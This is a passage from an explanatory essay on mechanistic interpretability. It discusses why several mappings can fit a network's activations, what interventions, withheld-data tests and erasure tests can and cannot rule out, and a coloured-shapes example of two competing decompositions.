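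The same thing can happen with a more plausible rule. Llama 3.1 8B might have a variable for carrying the one when it adds 27 and 64. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear mapping that often produced such changes. But when they erased the two dimensions the mapping used, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Models can sometimes compensate for this kind of damage, so the result isn't conclusive. However, they could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests the link between the signal and the answer came from the mapping.

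Several accurate descriptions can also fit the same activations, even when none of them is contrived. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be more than one mapping between a network and a higher-level description of it. Slots and tensor products turned out to be the same formula. Edits that assumed an onion encoding, in which each position in a sequence is stored at a different magnitude, worked even in networks large enough not to need that encoding.

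The analyst's vocabulary matters too. Keser and colleagues extract a hierarchy of categories from a vision-language model by clustering its vectors for a set of concepts and naming the clusters from a list. They supply both the concepts and the list. In their example, a model might group a frog, a cat, a dog and a horse by biology or by the usual background of their photographs. The method can show which grouping fits the vectors better, but it can't return a category that isn't on the list.

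### What each remedy rules out

Interventions rule out information that has no effect on the output, such as information in the neuron with no outgoing connections, but they are less useful for determining which predicates a network uses. In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues changed a stone's owner by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours", which cut the average number of errors in the predicted moves on the new board from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which used the non-linear probe for black and white, cut it to 0.12. At any moment, changing a stone to black and changing it to "mine" can be the same change, so intervening with the wrong predicates, black and white, worked almost as well as intervening with the right ones.

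Editing also can't show that a network always needs a representation it uses. Late in the game, the Othello network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, yet editing its representation of the board still changed its moves as expected. The network may have a shortcut for nearly full boards alongside its usual method.

Testing a mapping on combinations withheld from its training rules out mappings that memorise. The researchers who proved the 2025 theorem trained their flexible mapping on one set of names, and it failed on another, just as DISCOVER failed on withheld pairs in the network with random vectors. But the rule about women and plural verbs passes this test, because a direction that separates men from women also separates them in new sentences. The mapping for that rule worked on sentences withheld from its training.

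The theorem no longer applies if researchers restrict which mappings they allow, but any restriction assumes part of the answer. If they allow only linear mappings, for example, they will miss a decomposition that the network encodes nonlinearly, as in an onion representation. Without a restriction, they can find any algorithm in any network. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the restriction. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy is a partial check, because a mapping that works equally well on both is little evidence of what training produced.

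Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders don't require the analyst to choose predicates in advance, but the dictionary they produce isn't unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised method can recover the underlying variables from data alone. It compares the problem to finding which of two iron filings is magnetised, which requires a magnet because looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal it.

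To distinguish two things in a network's representations, an analyst often needs data in which they vary separately. One method compares texts before and after a change and can recover the concepts that changed, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if they always change together. Similarly, stones in Othello never move, so ordinary games can't show whether a network represents stones or only squares.

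The remedies have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The carry variable passed its swap tests with a linear mapping and failed only the erasure test. The case for a variable would be stronger if the mapping were simple and worked on withheld combinations, and if erasing the variable damaged the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

### Two decompositions of one picture

Williams and colleagues question whether researchers should look for one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on their purpose, without asking which are the real parts of an animal. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem that autoencoders of different sizes find different features. This argument works when the descriptions are at different levels and agree about what an edit to the network would do. If two decompositions predict different results from the same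 edit, they can't both be right, and the researcher's purpose alone can't determine which one is.

Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that we can divide into variables in two ways without changing its outputs. The same can happen with coloured shapes. Suppose every picture contains one square and one circle, each green or blue, and a network represents each picture with three numbers. The first is 1 if the square is green and −1 if it is blue. The second does the same for the circle. The third is 1 if the colours match and −1 if they don't.

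| Picture | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| Green square, green circle | (1, 1, 1) |
| Green square, blue circle | (1, −1, −1) |
| Blue square, green circle | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue square, blue circle | (−1, −1, 1) |

One analyst thinks the network represents two objects, each with its own colour, as in Green(a) and Green(b), and that the third number is a by-product. Another thinks it represents the square's colour and a relation, as in Green(a) and SameColour(a, b), and that the second number is the by-product. Any two of the numbers determine the third, so both analysts can account for every vector in the table and every correct answer about the pictures.

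They then take the green square and blue circle, (1, −1, −1), and change only the first number, which gives (−1, −1, −1). Both agree that the square should now be blue. They disagree about the rest:

| What the later layers use | Circle's colour | Do the colours match? |
|---|---|---|
| The colours of both objects | Blue | Yes |
| The square's colour and the relation | Green | No |
| A separate number for each question | Blue | No |

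According to the first analyst, the circle is still blue, so the colours now match. According to the second, the colours still differ, so the circle must have become green. The third row shows a possibility that neither considered, which is that the network might read the answer to each question from a separate number. In that case, it will answer that both shapes are blue and that their colours differ.

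The experiment works only if the analysts leave the other two numbers alone. If the first analyst also updates the number she considers a by-product, she gets (−1, −1, 1), the ordinary vector for two blue shapes. If the second analyst does the same with his, he gets (−1, 1, −1), the ordinary vector for a blue square and a green circle. Any network that answers correctly about ordinary pictures will then give the answers both analysts predict.

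The analysts can only tell the decompositions apart by using a vector that no picture produces. Nothing in its training would make the network respond sensibly to such a vector, so one strange answer would be weak evidence. The first analyst would have good evidence for her view if the network gave the answers in the first row for edits to all four pictures, and also when the analysts edited the circle's colour instead. The analysts chose which two decompositions to compare, but the network's weights determine which of the three numbers its answer about the circle depends on.
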